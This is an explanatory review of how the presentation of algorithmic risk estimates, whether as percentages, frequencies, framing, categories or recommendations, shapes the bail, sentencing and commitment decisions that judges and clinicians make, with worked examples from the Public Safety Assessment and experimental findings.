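# How the presentation of risk estimates affects whether decision-makers accept and act on algorithmic predictions

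## How a statistical estimate becomes a score, a category or a recommendation

A risk assessment tool uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to do a specified thing, such as miss a court date, within a stated period. Courts and parole boards consult these tools when they set bail, pass sentence or consider early release. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) puts the number in use worldwide at more than 200. Most appear to rest on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges. The tool's output may be a percentage, a word such as "high", or a proposed course of action, which a person reads before deciding. Researchers in law, psychology and economics have studied whether the format affects decisions when the underlying prediction stays the same.

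### One defendant, six forms

Take a hypothetical man awaiting trial. Of every 100 past defendants with his score, 30 had a new arrest within two years. Among all defendants the figure was 20 in 100. A report to the judge could express his risk in any of these forms:

| Form | What the judge reads | Can the judge get back to 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 30% chance of rearrest within two years | Yes |
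| Frequency | 30 of 100 people with this score have a new arrest within two years | Yes |
| Complement | 70% chance of no rearrest within two years | Yes, by subtraction |
| Relative risk | 1.5 times the average defendant's risk of rearrest | Only if the report also gives the average |
| Category | High risk | No, or at best a range |
| Recommendation | Release with monthly reporting | No |

The 30% is an absolute risk, meaning the share of people with a given score who have the outcome. It describes that group, and nobody can observe a 30% risk in the man himself, because he will either be arrested again or not.

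Relative risk compares the arrest rate in a defendant's group with the rate in a reference group, here all defendants. If the rates are 30% and 20%, the relative risk is 1.5. Rates of 3% and 2% give the same ratio, so relative risk doesn't show how common arrest is. It also depends on which outcome the report counts. In the first example, 70% of the defendant's group avoid arrest, compared with 80% of all defendants, a ratio of 0.875. A report could therefore describe the defendant as 50% more likely than average to be arrested or 12.5% less likely than average to avoid arrest.

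A category needs a cut-off, the score at which the label changes. If "high" starts at 25%, the man is high risk. If it starts at 40%, he is moderate, and nothing about him has changed. Desmarais and Lowder (2019), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, a primer for judges and lawyers, call the choice of label "a policy decision, not a scientific one". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi agree, and the reason is a trade-off: a lower cut-off flags more people who would never have reoffended, while a higher one misses more who will. Different tools also divide people differently. Greene and colleagues cite the Iowa case *State v. Gordon*, in which a three-category tool put a man at high risk of sexual reoffending and a five-category tool called him average. (The tools differed in more than their number of categories, so the labels alone may not explain the conflict.)

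### From a criminal record to a score

One example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation now called Arnold Ventures created in 2013 for pretrial release decisions. Four US states use it statewide. *Implementing the PSA* lists more than a hundred counties and cities that use it, and is published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the national initiative that supports the tool's users.

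The developers assembled 1.5 million case records and built the tool on about 750,000 of them, all from people whom courts had released, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each recorded fact shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and rounded the results to whole points. The tool uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and past record to make three predictions: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence.

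Suppose the hypothetical man is 30 and faces a non-violent charge, and that he had another case pending when he was arrested. He has one misdemeanor conviction, has never been incarcerated, and missed one court date in the past two years. Under the scoring rules in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), he gets three points on the new-arrest scale for the pending case, one for the conviction and one for the missed date, for a total of five out of a possible 13. A conversion table turns five or six points into a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the development data, 30% of people with a score of 4 had a new arrest. The example also uses 30%, but over two years, whereas the PSA counts arrests only during pretrial release.

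His failure-to-appear score is also 4, and people with that score had a 31% rate of missed hearings. He has two points for violence, too few for a "flag".

Each conversion removes detail. On the scale for new arrests, fourteen possible point totals become six scores. The violence scale loses more, because its six scores are reduced to a flag that is either present or absent. Stanford Law School gives the rate of new violent arrest for each of those six scores: 1.3%, 2.5% and 3.9% for people without a flag, and 4.3%, 6.1% and 11.1% for people with one. The rates on either side of the cut-off therefore differ by only 0.4 percentage points, while the rates among flagged groups differ by as much as 6.8. A judge who sees only the flag cannot tell which score the defendant received, or that even in the highest-scoring group nearly nine in ten people had no new violent arrest.

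The meaning of a score also varies from place to place. The Montana Pretrial Advisory Committee's *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2021) lists local and national rates side by side. With a new-arrest score of 4, 75% of people in Montana stayed arrest-free, compared with 68% in the national data. At a score of 6, the figures were 65% and 47%. A court that adopts the PSA doesn't know its own rates at first, so it has to use rates from elsewhere until it has collected enough cases.

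### Where policy begins

The scores come from a fixed formula that local courts may not alter. The formula involves human choices, such as what to count as a failure and how to round, but researchers can check its predictions against what happened. A local committee, usually including judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and jail staff, then draws up a grid with one score along each side and decides which level of release goes in each box. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the grid's entire appearance, including its colors, to the committee.

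Two states' grids give similar results for the hypothetical man. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) puts him in a yellow box, which means release with one phone call and one meeting a month. Montana's grid puts him at Release Level 2, with a check-in at least monthly. The grids differ for a defendant who scores 6 on both scales. New Jersey's box is red and reads "No Release Recommended", while Montana's calls for release with check-ins twice a month because the state's guide reserves detention for capital charges. Both states use the same points and scores, and much of the difference comes from the law and the committees' tolerance for risk.

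In New Jersey, the charge can also change the recommendation. A carjacking charge leads to "No Release Recommended" regardless of the scores, and certain other charges raise the recommendation by a level. In 2022, a new statute required pretrial staff to recommend against release for specified gun offenses (New Jersey Courts, 2022). The statute changed the recommendation for some defendants without any change in their estimated risk.

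In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), a case reviewed by the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court, the trial judge received low risk scores alongside a recommendation against release. Prosecutors had charged a 20-year-old man with attempting to sexually assault a child. He scored 1 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrests, with no violence flag. In the data used to develop the tool, people with those scores had a 10% rate of failure to appear and a 15% rate of new arrests. The one-page report nevertheless read "Release Not Recommended" and gave no reason. The defense argued that the charge had automatically triggered the recommendation, but the appeals court didn't have enough information to determine whether it had. The trial judge, who seems to have given weight to the low scores, released the man. The appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration, partly because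 the scores didn't account for his serious juvenile record.

In 2018 Arnold Ventures replaced this design with a grid that applies only after a judge has decided on release. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells courts to drop recommendations of detention and automatic increases for serious charges. It also warns against using orange and red, which it says needlessly alarm decision-makers. A companion document, APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), advises courts to express scores as a likelihood of success, as Montana does. New Jersey's 2024 framework keeps the colors, the increases and the recommendations of detention. APPR calls the conditions in its own grid "presumptive", meaning a starting point for the judge, but they are still recommendations in the ordinary sense because they propose an action.

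### Three changes that often arrive together

Between the 30% and the red or yellow box, three different things can happen to an estimate.

**Rewording** changes how an estimate is expressed but keeps the same information. Changing "30% rearrested" to "30 in 100 rearrested" or "70% not rearrested" is rewording. Choosing between an outcome and its complement is called framing, and APPR's advice to report success is an example.

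**Coarsening** discards information. A judge who reads "high risk" or "violence flag: yes" knows less than one who reads the rate. A relative risk that includes the baseline, such as "1.5 times the average of 20%", is a rewording of the estimate, but "1.5 times the average" on its own is a coarsening because it leaves out the absolute risk.

A recommendation goes beyond the estimate by proposing what to do, and it reflects someone's view of how much risk is acceptable.

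Real reports freely mix estimates, scores, categories and recommendations, and a category label such as "high" suggests a response as well as naming a range. This makes the effects of each hard for researchers to separate. If one group of judges reads "30%" and another reads "high risk, detain", a difference in their decisions could come from the lost detail, the alarming word or the proposed action.

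The wording of a recommendation can also make it ambiguous. The report in *C.W.* followed "Release Not Recommended" with the conditions to impose "If Released". Some readers could take these as two equal options, but court administrators had meant detention to be the preferred one. In March 2017, they shortened the text to "No release recommended".

### What counts as an effect

Studies also differ in what they measure after showing someone an estimate. Some test understanding, such as whether the judge can say how many people in 100 had a new arrest. Others ask about trust in the tool or about perceived risk, such as whether 30% feels large or small. Still others measure uptake, meaning a change in the judge's own estimate or in the decision. Medical researchers make similar distinctions. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a systematic review, sorts outcomes into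 perception, decision or intention, action, and memory.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures trust and acceptance separately. It asks users how much they trust the AI and tracks a "switch rate", which is how often users who first disagreed with the AI switch to its answer.

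Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved. Say a judge first guesses a 50% risk, then sees the tool's 30%, and settles on 40%. She has covered half the distance:

(50 − 40) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.5

A value of 0 means she ignored the estimate and 1 means she adopted it.

Both measures require a record of the person's judgment before they saw the tool's output. Working courts rarely keep one and tend to count agreement with the recommendations instead. Washington, DC's Pretrial Services Agency (2026) reports that initial release orders matched its recommendations in 83% of cases in 2025, up from 69% in 2023. But the release rate in 2025 was 89%, and a judge who would have released most of these people anyway will agree with most recommendations to release them. The agreement rate therefore doesn't measure how many decisions the advice changed. *From Trust to Appropriate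 Reliance* (2026) makes the same objection to agreement as a measure in laboratory studies. Counts of overrides, the decisions that depart from a recommendation, have the same problem.

An effect at one stage may also fail to carry over to the next. The judge who moved from 50% to 40% will change her decision only if her threshold for detention lies between those two numbers. If she detains people only above 60%, she releases the man at either estimate, and with a threshold of 35% she detains him at either. The law may also rule out detention, and judges weigh considerations besides risk. A recommendation might also change her decision without changing her estimate, by persuading her that a 50% risk is tolerable.

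*Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a scoping review, reports that negative wording improved comprehension compared with positive wording in one study. Across 11 studies, however, it made little or no difference to what people said they would choose. The reviewers rate the certainty of both results as low.

### Who reads the estimate

Pretrial staff look up the nine facts for the PSA, and software calculates the scores. The report then goes to the judge and, in most places, to the prosecutor and defense lawyer, as APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* describes. Probation officers, parole boards and immigration officers use other tools, and many experiments recruit members of the public in place of these decision-makers.

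Few of these decision-makers have studied statistics. American judges and lawyers usually qualify through law school, where the subject is optional at best, and the primer by Desmarais and Lowder starts by explaining what a risk factor is. But a lack of statistical training may not be the only difficulty. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) gave eight sitting judges hypothetical PSA reports with an added note on how the recommendation would differ if one fact about the defendant were different. The judges first thought the note described a real change in the defendant's record. Once they understood it, they disregarded it, and none of their decisions changed. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training explains this response. Judges routinely ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act, but they do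 not ask what would have followed if the defendant had a different past.

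## Why the form of an estimate can change a decision

Decision theory offers a benchmark for what a judge would decide if format made no difference. A judge choosing between release and detention can make two mistakes: she can detain someone who would have had no new arrest, or release someone who goes on to be arrested. Call the cost of a mistaken detention c1, the cost of a mistaken release c2, and the defendant's risk of arrest p. Releasing him carries an expected loss of p × c2, and detaining him carries one of (1 − p) × c1. Detention has the lower expected loss when

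p × c2 > (1 − p) × c1, which rearranges to p > c1 ÷ (c1 + c2).

Suppose the judge considers a mistaken release three times as bad as a mistaken detention, and assigns them losses of 3 and 1. Her threshold for detention is then 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. The hypothetical defendant's 30% risk is above that threshold, so she detains him, because the expected loss is 0.7 if she detains him and 0.9 if she releases him.

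Real bail decisions involve legal limits and release conditions that the formula leaves out. People also disagree about how harmful each kind of error is, and some surveys ask judges for their thresholds directly. But with the rule, we can tell when a format has changed a decision and how much harm the change did.

### Rewording the estimate

The formula contains only a probability and two costs, so the judge should detain the man however the report words his 30% risk. Psychologists call this principle description invariance. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) explains that people often violate it. For example, they rate a medical treatment more highly when told that 85% of patients survive than when told that 15% die.

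Misperceiving probabilities is not enough to explain framing effects, in which the wording of an estimate changes the decision. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) uses a standard psychological formula in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. In its illustration, a loan manager who reads that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying acts as if the chance were 67%. The same formula turns a 30% risk of arrest into about 40%, so a judge who detains anyone whose risk is above 35% would detain a man she should release. It also turns a 70% chance of no arrest into about 60%, so she would make the same mistake under either wording. For the wording to change her decision, she would need some other bias, such as a tendency to give extra weight to whichever outcome the report names.

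The traditional explanation is that words carry associations. As Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it, "75% lean" beef sounds better than "25% fat" beef, and researchers in this tradition call the resulting difference in ratings a bias because the labels are logically equivalent.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, reject that inference. Speakers don't choose between logically equivalent phrases at random, so a listener can learn something from the choice. They call frames "information equivalent" only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

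McKenzie and colleagues describe several experiments that support this view. In one, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount. When the experimenter asked for the "half-empty" cup, they tended to offer the one that had started full. In another, people describing a research team to a manager were more likely to report the number of its successes if the team was strong. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

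A basketball experiment tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect. Participants valued a player more highly after reading that he "made 40% of shots" than after reading that he "missed 60%". A second group guessed the typical player's success rate, and their guesses were lower after reading "made" than after reading "missed". The researchers then showed those guesses to a third group. This group's ratings of the player differed in a similar way, even though they saw both of his percentages. In a follow-up, the framing effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball well, presumably because they already knew what was typical.

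By the same reasoning, if a pretrial officer chooses to tell a judge that 30% of people like this defendant are rearrested, the judge might reasonably infer that 30% is high for that court. If the officer adds that the average is 20%, the judge has little need to infer anything from the officer's choice to mention the figure.

Software that uses the same wording for every defendant gives the judge no such clue about any particular one. McKenzie and colleagues accept the equivalent point about experiments, where random assignment makes the frame uninformative. The form's designers did choose its wording, though. APPR's advice to report success rates may reflect a view about how courts should treat defendants, and a judge new to the form could take the wording as a hint of that view. But the hint is the same for every defendant, and a judge who has already read many reports learns nothing new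 from it.

People may respond to a frame even when the speaker seems to have had little choice in using it. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 participants. Reducing the speaker's apparent freedom to choose a frame should have weakened the framing effect if listeners were responding to that choice, but it did so only occasionally. Making the speaker and listener competitors weakened the effect consistently. A prosecutor's "30% rearrested" may therefore have less influence than the same words in an official report. The first result also weakens the case that framing effects in software are rational, since readers may be carrying over a habit from conversation or reacting to the associations of the words.

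McKenzie and colleagues have another defense, which doesn't depend on who chose the words. They argue that people's values are often imprecise. A judge might think a mistaken release is between two and four times as bad as a mistaken detention, without being able to narrow the range. Her threshold then lies anywhere from 20% to 33%, so at a risk of 30% her values don't determine the decision. If she detains under one wording and releases under the other, neither decision is an error by her own standards. That seems right as an account of her rationality, but it doesn't address fairness to defendants. Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, and wording is a poor reason to detain one defendant and release another.

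### Replacing the number with a category

If the report describes the man only as "moderate" risk, a category with an average risk of 22%, the judge compares 22% with her threshold of 25% and releases him. She has reasoned correctly from the information she has, but the expected loss from releasing him is 0.9, compared with 0.7 from detaining him.

The average damage across the category is smaller. If a third of its members have a risk of 30% and the rest have a risk of 18%, the average risk is 22%. With the exact estimates, the judge would detain the higher-risk group and release the others, for an average loss of about 0.59 per person. With only the label, she would release everyone, for an average loss of 0.66.

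A better cut-off could remove this loss. If the category changed at exactly 25%, a judge who used that threshold for detention and relied only on the tool could make the same decision for everyone with the same label. But judges have different thresholds, and they learn things in court that the tool doesn't measure. For example, two defendants labeled "above 25%" might have estimates of 26% and 60%. If the judge learns something about each that halves his odds of arrest, their risks fall to about 15% and 43%. With a 25% threshold, she should release the first and detain the second, but she can't tell from the label which is which.

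Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2024), in *Coarse Information Design*, ask where to place a limited number of cut-offs. When more information helps the user, the bands between them should be narrowest where cases are common and where a small difference in the estimate matters most to the decision. The PSA's violence flag, which starts at a risk of about 4%, looks odd by this standard. A 4% threshold for detention would suit a judge who considers a mistaken release 24 times as bad as a mistaken detention. A judge who considers it 12 times as bad would need a cut-off near 8%, well inside the flagged group.

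The case for categories starts from the fact that judges don't follow the formula. Take one who gives the tool too little weight. Her own guess is 15%, the tool's estimate is 30%, and she moves halfway, to 22.5%. She releases the man. Suppose instead that the report tells her only that he is above 25%, and that people above that line have an average risk of 45%. Moving halfway now takes her to 30%, and she detains him. Grouping his case with clearer ones has offset her bias. (This is an improvement only if the tool deserves more weight than she gives it.)

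*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) develops this argument for a wide range of biases and tests it with 150 loan specialists. The participants approved or denied loan applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision. Some saw an AI's probability, while others saw only whether its score was above a cut-off. Participants given a 50% cut-off, the threshold when wrongly approving and wrongly denying a loan are equally bad, were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the probability. Cut-offs of 30% and 70% worked less well, so the benefit depended on the choice of cut-off.

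Strikingly, the people with less information did better. But the specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's, so one of the main disadvantages of coarsening did not apply. A yes-or-no signal at the decision threshold is also almost a recommendation. The benefit may not be general, since Dreyfuss and Hoong note that coarsening brought no improvement in a fact-checking experiment with online participants.

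Categories might also make judges more consistent with each other. One judge may find a 30% risk alarming and another may find it mild, but both know how their court usually treats "moderate" defendants. Judges can still agree on the wrong decision, though. Given the costs above, both could wrongly release the man at 30%.

Distrust is another argument for coarse reports. Xu and Dean model a user who knows that the algorithm's designer wants different decisions than the user does and may distort the estimates to get them. In that model, an exact figure isn't credible, and the designer can communicate only a range. This argument is weaker for a tool like the PSA, whose formula is public.

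### Adding a recommendation

A recommendation can change a decision even when the judge already has the exact estimate and believes it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) starts from the same threshold and adds the assumption that a mistake is worse for the judge if she made it against advice. If she releases a man despite a recommendation to detain him, and police arrest him a week later, she may have to explain her decision.

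Suppose a mistaken detention adds 1 to her loss if the tool recommended release. Her loss from that mistake is then 2, and her threshold rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%. Suppose also that a mistaken release adds 2 to her loss if the tool recommended detention. Her loss from that mistake is then 5, and her threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%.

| Recommendation | Judge detains above | Defendant at 20% | Defendant at 30% |
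|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | Release | Detain |
| Release | 40% | Release | Release |
| Detain | About 17% | Detain | Detain |

The judge's beliefs about the two men are the same in every row. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that only she bears the extra costs, so the loss to the public still depends on the original costs of 1 and 3. By that measure, releasing the man at 30% raises the expected loss from 0.7 to 0.9, and detaining the man at 20% raises it from 0.6 to 0.8. The problem is worst in uncertain cases, because a judge who knew what a defendant would do could override the tool without fear of a mistake.

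Defying advice can be riskier for decision-makers than following it, partly because a bad outcome can bring an audit or public criticism. The pressure to follow advice is probably stronger when the advice is to detain. A mistaken release against advice can become a scandal, but a mistaken detention usually goes unnoticed because nobody observes what the defendant would have done if released.

The extra cost could also be psychological. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, people judge outcomes from a reference point and give losses more weight than gains. McLaughlin and Spiess derive their extra costs by taking the recommended action as the reference point. If losses count twice as much as gains, the extra costs equal the original ones, 1 and 3, and the thresholds become 40% after "release" and about 14% after "detain".

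A recommendation could also work by protecting the judge from blame. If following a "release" recommendation halves the blame for a mistaken release, from 3 to 1.5, her threshold is 1 ÷ 2.5, which is 40% again. We can't tell from her decisions alone whether she is avoiding a penalty for defying the tool or gaining protection by following it, because her threshold depends only on the ratio of the weights she gives the two errors.

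McLaughlin and Spiess's main model assumes that the judge and the designer agree about the original costs, but they acknowledge that recommendations may help if the two disagree. Suppose the designer wants a threshold of 25%, but the judge fears criticism and treats a mistaken release as nine times as bad as a mistaken detention. Without a recommendation, she detains above 10%. A "release" recommendation that doubles her cost of a mistaken detention raises her threshold to 18%, which is closer to what the designer wants.

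### Withholding advice

In the model, if the judge already sees the estimate and weighs errors as the designer does, a recommendation adds no information and can only distort her decision. Removing the recommendation may not prevent this distortion, because the estimate can imply one. For example, a doctor may read a high risk score as advice to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore consider withholding the score when it falls near the threshold.

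Suppose the tool's estimate is 26% and the report recommends detention. The judge learns that the man has just started a job and lowers her own estimate to 20%. She would release him without the recommendation, but it has lowered her threshold for detention to 17%, so she detains him. Now suppose the report gives neither a score nor a recommendation for estimates between 20% and 30%. She starts from the average for that band, say 25%, lowers it because of the job, and releases him.

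If the report withholds scores near the threshold, the judge can't tell an estimate of 21% from one of 29%. In McLaughlin and Spiess's worked example, withholding scores in a narrow band around the threshold still does more good than harm, because an estimate so close to the threshold gives little guidance about the right decision, while the pressure to comply can be large. The trade-off is easier if the report previously gave only "release" or "detain", without scores, because adding a "no recommendation" option then lets the judge know that the risk is intermediate.

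This assumes that giving no estimate does not itself put pressure on a judge. She might read the blank as a warning, or fear that she will take all the blame for a mistake, and courts would have to test whether either happens.

Showing people an algorithm's estimate every time seems to make some of their predictions worse. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) examines a dataset of predictions that people made before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. Their first answers were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases and strictly more accurate in 36%. In about a third of the cases where the person was strictly more accurate, they did worse after seeing the algorithm's estimate. These figures probably overstate how often withholding the estimate would help. If an arrest occurs, someone who guessed 40% is counted as more accurate than an algorithm that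 estimated 30%, even if 30% was the better estimate. A designer would also have to know in advance which first answers will be good in order to decide when to withhold the estimate.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tried to build that knowledge into the advice. Each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with recommendations from one of several algorithms, assigned at random. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice only when they were unsure. People who received its recommendations did better than both people without help and the best algorithm on its own. This result supports aiming advice at cases where the person is unsure, whereas the earlier model supports withholding it where the tool is uncertain. A court could try to do both, but it would need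 a record of how its judges decide without advice.

### Telling changed beliefs from changed incentives

When a judge follows a recommendation to detain, she may have concluded that the man is riskier than she thought, or she may find release harder to defend even though her view of the risk hasn't changed. The most direct test is to ask for her estimate of the risk before and after she sees the recommendation. The estimate should change along with the decision if her belief has changed, and stay the same if only her incentives have.

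Researchers can also give the recommendation to judges who already have the score and know the rule that turns scores into recommendations. The recommendation then adds no information, so any effect it has points to incentives. Alex Albright's study of bail judges in Kentucky tests this explanation in a working system. The inference holds only if the judges know the rule. In New Jersey, for example, a serious charge can trigger "detain" automatically, and a judge who doesn't know this may mistake the recommendation for new evidence about risk.

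Another test is whether a tool's recommendations still affect decisions after judges learn that it performs no better than chance. The recommendations should then stop changing judges' beliefs, but could still affect decisions in a court that records every override.

The two accounts also differ on which defendants are affected. With the costs used here, a change in incentives alone can lead to release only for defendants whose risk the judge puts between 25% and 40%, and to jail only for those between about 17% and 25%. A change in belief isn't limited to these ranges, since a judge with little information of her own might raise her estimate from 10% to 50% because of the tool's advice.

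Finally, researchers could vary who learns about an override. If judges comply because they fear criticism, keeping overrides confidential should weaken the effect. Confidentiality would not remove an effect caused by loss aversion or a changed belief, so researchers would still need the judge's own estimate to tell those two apart.

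## Experiments that reword the same number

Many of the experiments on wording concern psychiatric patients rather than defendants awaiting trial. In most American states, courts can commit people to a hospital against their will if they have a mental disorder and are dangerous. Psychologists and psychiatrists advise on how likely a patient is to become violent. In a typical experiment, all participants read about the same patient, and only how the risk is expressed differs between groups. If the groups' responses differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

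### How the answer scale changes the estimate

Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, studied how people estimate probabilities. They recruited 191 young adults, most of them university students, and gave each one 32 short descriptions of mental patients. The descriptions differed in eight facts, such as whether the patient had delusions or had ever assaulted anyone. Participants estimated the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. They also said whether the patient was dangerous and whether to force treatment if the patient refused to enter the hospital.

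Half of the participants circled a probability on a scale that ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The others had a scale with many small values, including 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and a top option of "greater than 40%". The average estimate was 44% on the scale of tens and 12% on the scale with small values. (Slovic and Monahan counted each "greater than 40%" as 70%, so the cap doesn't explain the gap.)

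The results were much the same in a second experiment, in which 137 forensic clinicians with a median of 12 years in practice judged eight of the patients. Their average estimates were 41% and 19%.

Yet the two groups put the patients in almost the same order. The correlation between their average estimates for each patient was 0.95 among the young adults and 0.99 among the clinicians. Slovic and Monahan conclude that people used the scale to rank the patients, marking worrying ones high and harmless ones low, and paid little attention to the numbers on it.

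The same habit affects thresholds. Most of the young adults had a fairly consistent cut-off above which they called a patient dangerous. The median cut-off was 60% on the scale of tens and 20% on the scale with small values, each about 60% of the way along its scale. When clinicians gave an estimate of 20%, they called the patient dangerous in 2% of cases on the scale of tens and in 53% of cases on the scale with small values. Judges asked how high a risk justifies detention could therefore give very different answers depending on the options they are offered.

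The choice of scale affected decisions far less than estimates. The young adults wanted to force treatment in 49% of cases with the scale of tens and 40% with the small values. The clinicians wanted to force it in about 35% of cases on both scales, even though their stated probabilities fell by half. An effect on the number someone writes down is therefore weak evidence of an effect on what that person does.

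*Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) replaced the invented patients with summaries of actual cases and taught some participants how to estimate a probability. Questionnaires went to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied (28%). These clinicians still gave lower estimates when the scale offered more small values. Asking how many out of 100 similar patients would be violent, instead of asking for a probability, didn't remove the effect either.

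Slovic and Monahan's remedy was to guide clinicians with statistical studies of violence, which is roughly what a risk tool does. With a tool, the reader doesn't have to produce a number. But a reader with no firm sense of what 20% means must still decide whether it is a lot, and the wording may affect that judgment.

### "20%" and "20 out of 100"

*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005), a later review, describes the best-known result, which comes from the same research program. Experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read another expert's assessment of a patient, Mr. Jones, and decided whether to discharge him from the hospital. Of the clinicians who read that patients similar to Mr. Jones had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% refused to discharge him. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit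 one, 41% refused.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the wording changed the decision of about one clinician in five, which is a large effect given that both wordings express the same risk. Similarly, at a lower risk, clinicians rated Mr. Jones as more dangerous after reading "10 out of 100" than after reading "10%".

The proposed explanation is that frequencies make readers picture people. In follow-up studies, readers given percentages imagined one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody, while those given frequencies reported images such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". Slovic and colleagues call this "imaging the numerator", because the reader pictures the 20 violent patients and neglects the 80 others. They compare it to an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to a bowl with 1 in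 10, even though they knew the odds were worse.

In the mail survey, clinicians who answered in frequencies gave lower average estimates than those who answered in probabilities. This seemingly contrary result is what one would expect if "20 out of 100" feels more alarming than "20%", because a clinician with a given level of worry then needs a smaller frequency to express it. The survey supports this explanation, since at any given estimate, clinicians who had used the frequency scale judged the patient to be a higher risk than those who had used the probability scale.

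The two sentences about Mr. Jones may also differ slightly in meaning. "20 out of 100" implies that some of these patients will hurt someone, while a "20% chance" allows that perhaps none will. A careful reader wouldn't draw this distinction, but the frequency still sounds more definite. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who design decision aids for patients, warns against a different problem. Statements such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" leave out the group that the figure describes. That can't explain the result here, since both versions mentioned similar patients.

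If frequencies work by evoking mental images, a graphic description of the violence should have a similar effect. *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) tested this on 226 experienced clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. The study varied the format of the estimate and whether the violence was described vividly or blandly. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

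People who work with violent patients may have more frightening memories to draw on. But the prediction was about clinicians in general, and it failed for those who worked elsewhere. A pattern that researchers notice in one subgroup after the main prediction fails is more likely to be a fluke than one they predicted, so the difference between workplaces should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

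In a British experiment from the doctoral research behind *An Exploration of Barriers and Facilitators to Risk Assessment* (Jefferies-Sewell, 2016), 678 general adult psychiatrists read a short case and decided whether to admit the patient to the hospital. More of them chose admission when the risk appeared as a frequency than when the same risk appeared as a percentage (χ² = 7.43, p = 0.006). The experiment also varied whether the risk was labeled "high" or "low", which had an effect of about the same size.

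With 678 people split evenly between the two formats, a χ² of 7.43 corresponds to a format effect of at most about 10 percentage points. That is at most about half the 20-point difference in the case of Mr. Jones, although that case involved a different profession, country and decision.

### Naming violence or naming its absence

Scurich and John (2011), in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, gave participants a statistical estimate of a patient's risk of violence and asked them whether to commit him. They varied the level of risk and described it either as a probability of violence or as a probability of no violence. Participants generally chose commitment when told there was a 26% probability of violence, but release when told there was a 74% probability of no violence. The framing effect was strongest at moderate levels of risk.

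Under the decision rule from the previous section, the two choices in this reversal imply different values. Committing someone at a risk of 26% makes sense only if a mistaken release seems at least 2.8 times as bad as a mistaken commitment (74 ÷ 26 ≈ 2.8), and releasing him makes sense only if the ratio seems lower. McKenzie and colleagues argue that many people's values are too imprecise to settle which side they fall on. At a risk of 2% or 90%, nearly any plausible ratio leads to the same decision, so wording is less likely to change it.

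The usual explanation is that readers look for reasons to expect whichever outcome the wording names, which is violence in "26% probability of violence" and calm in "74% probability of no violence." ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021) applies this idea to bail. The behavioral design firm interviewed 21 New York City judges, along with prosecutors and defense lawyers, before helping to redesign the city's form. It noted that the statute, the lawyers and the judges all referred to the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, never to the chance that he would return. It also cited research in which lawyers gave higher probabilities to events described in more detail.

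Together, the two mechanisms imply that if readers picture the people in the numerator, a frequency should make them give more weight to whichever outcome the sentence names. "26 out of 100 will be violent" should alarm them more than "26%", and "74 out of 100 will not be violent" should reassure them more than "74%".

*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) reports a test of this kind with descriptions of medicines. In three of four cases, people thought side effects more likely when the description gave the chance of having them instead of the chance of not having them, and also when it used frequencies instead of percentages. But the two changes didn't interact significantly, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. Frequencies seem to have made people more worried in general, and picturing the numerator doesn't explain that. The test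 was coarse, because participants could answer only in whole percentages and two of the medicines had risks of 0.1% and 0.01%.

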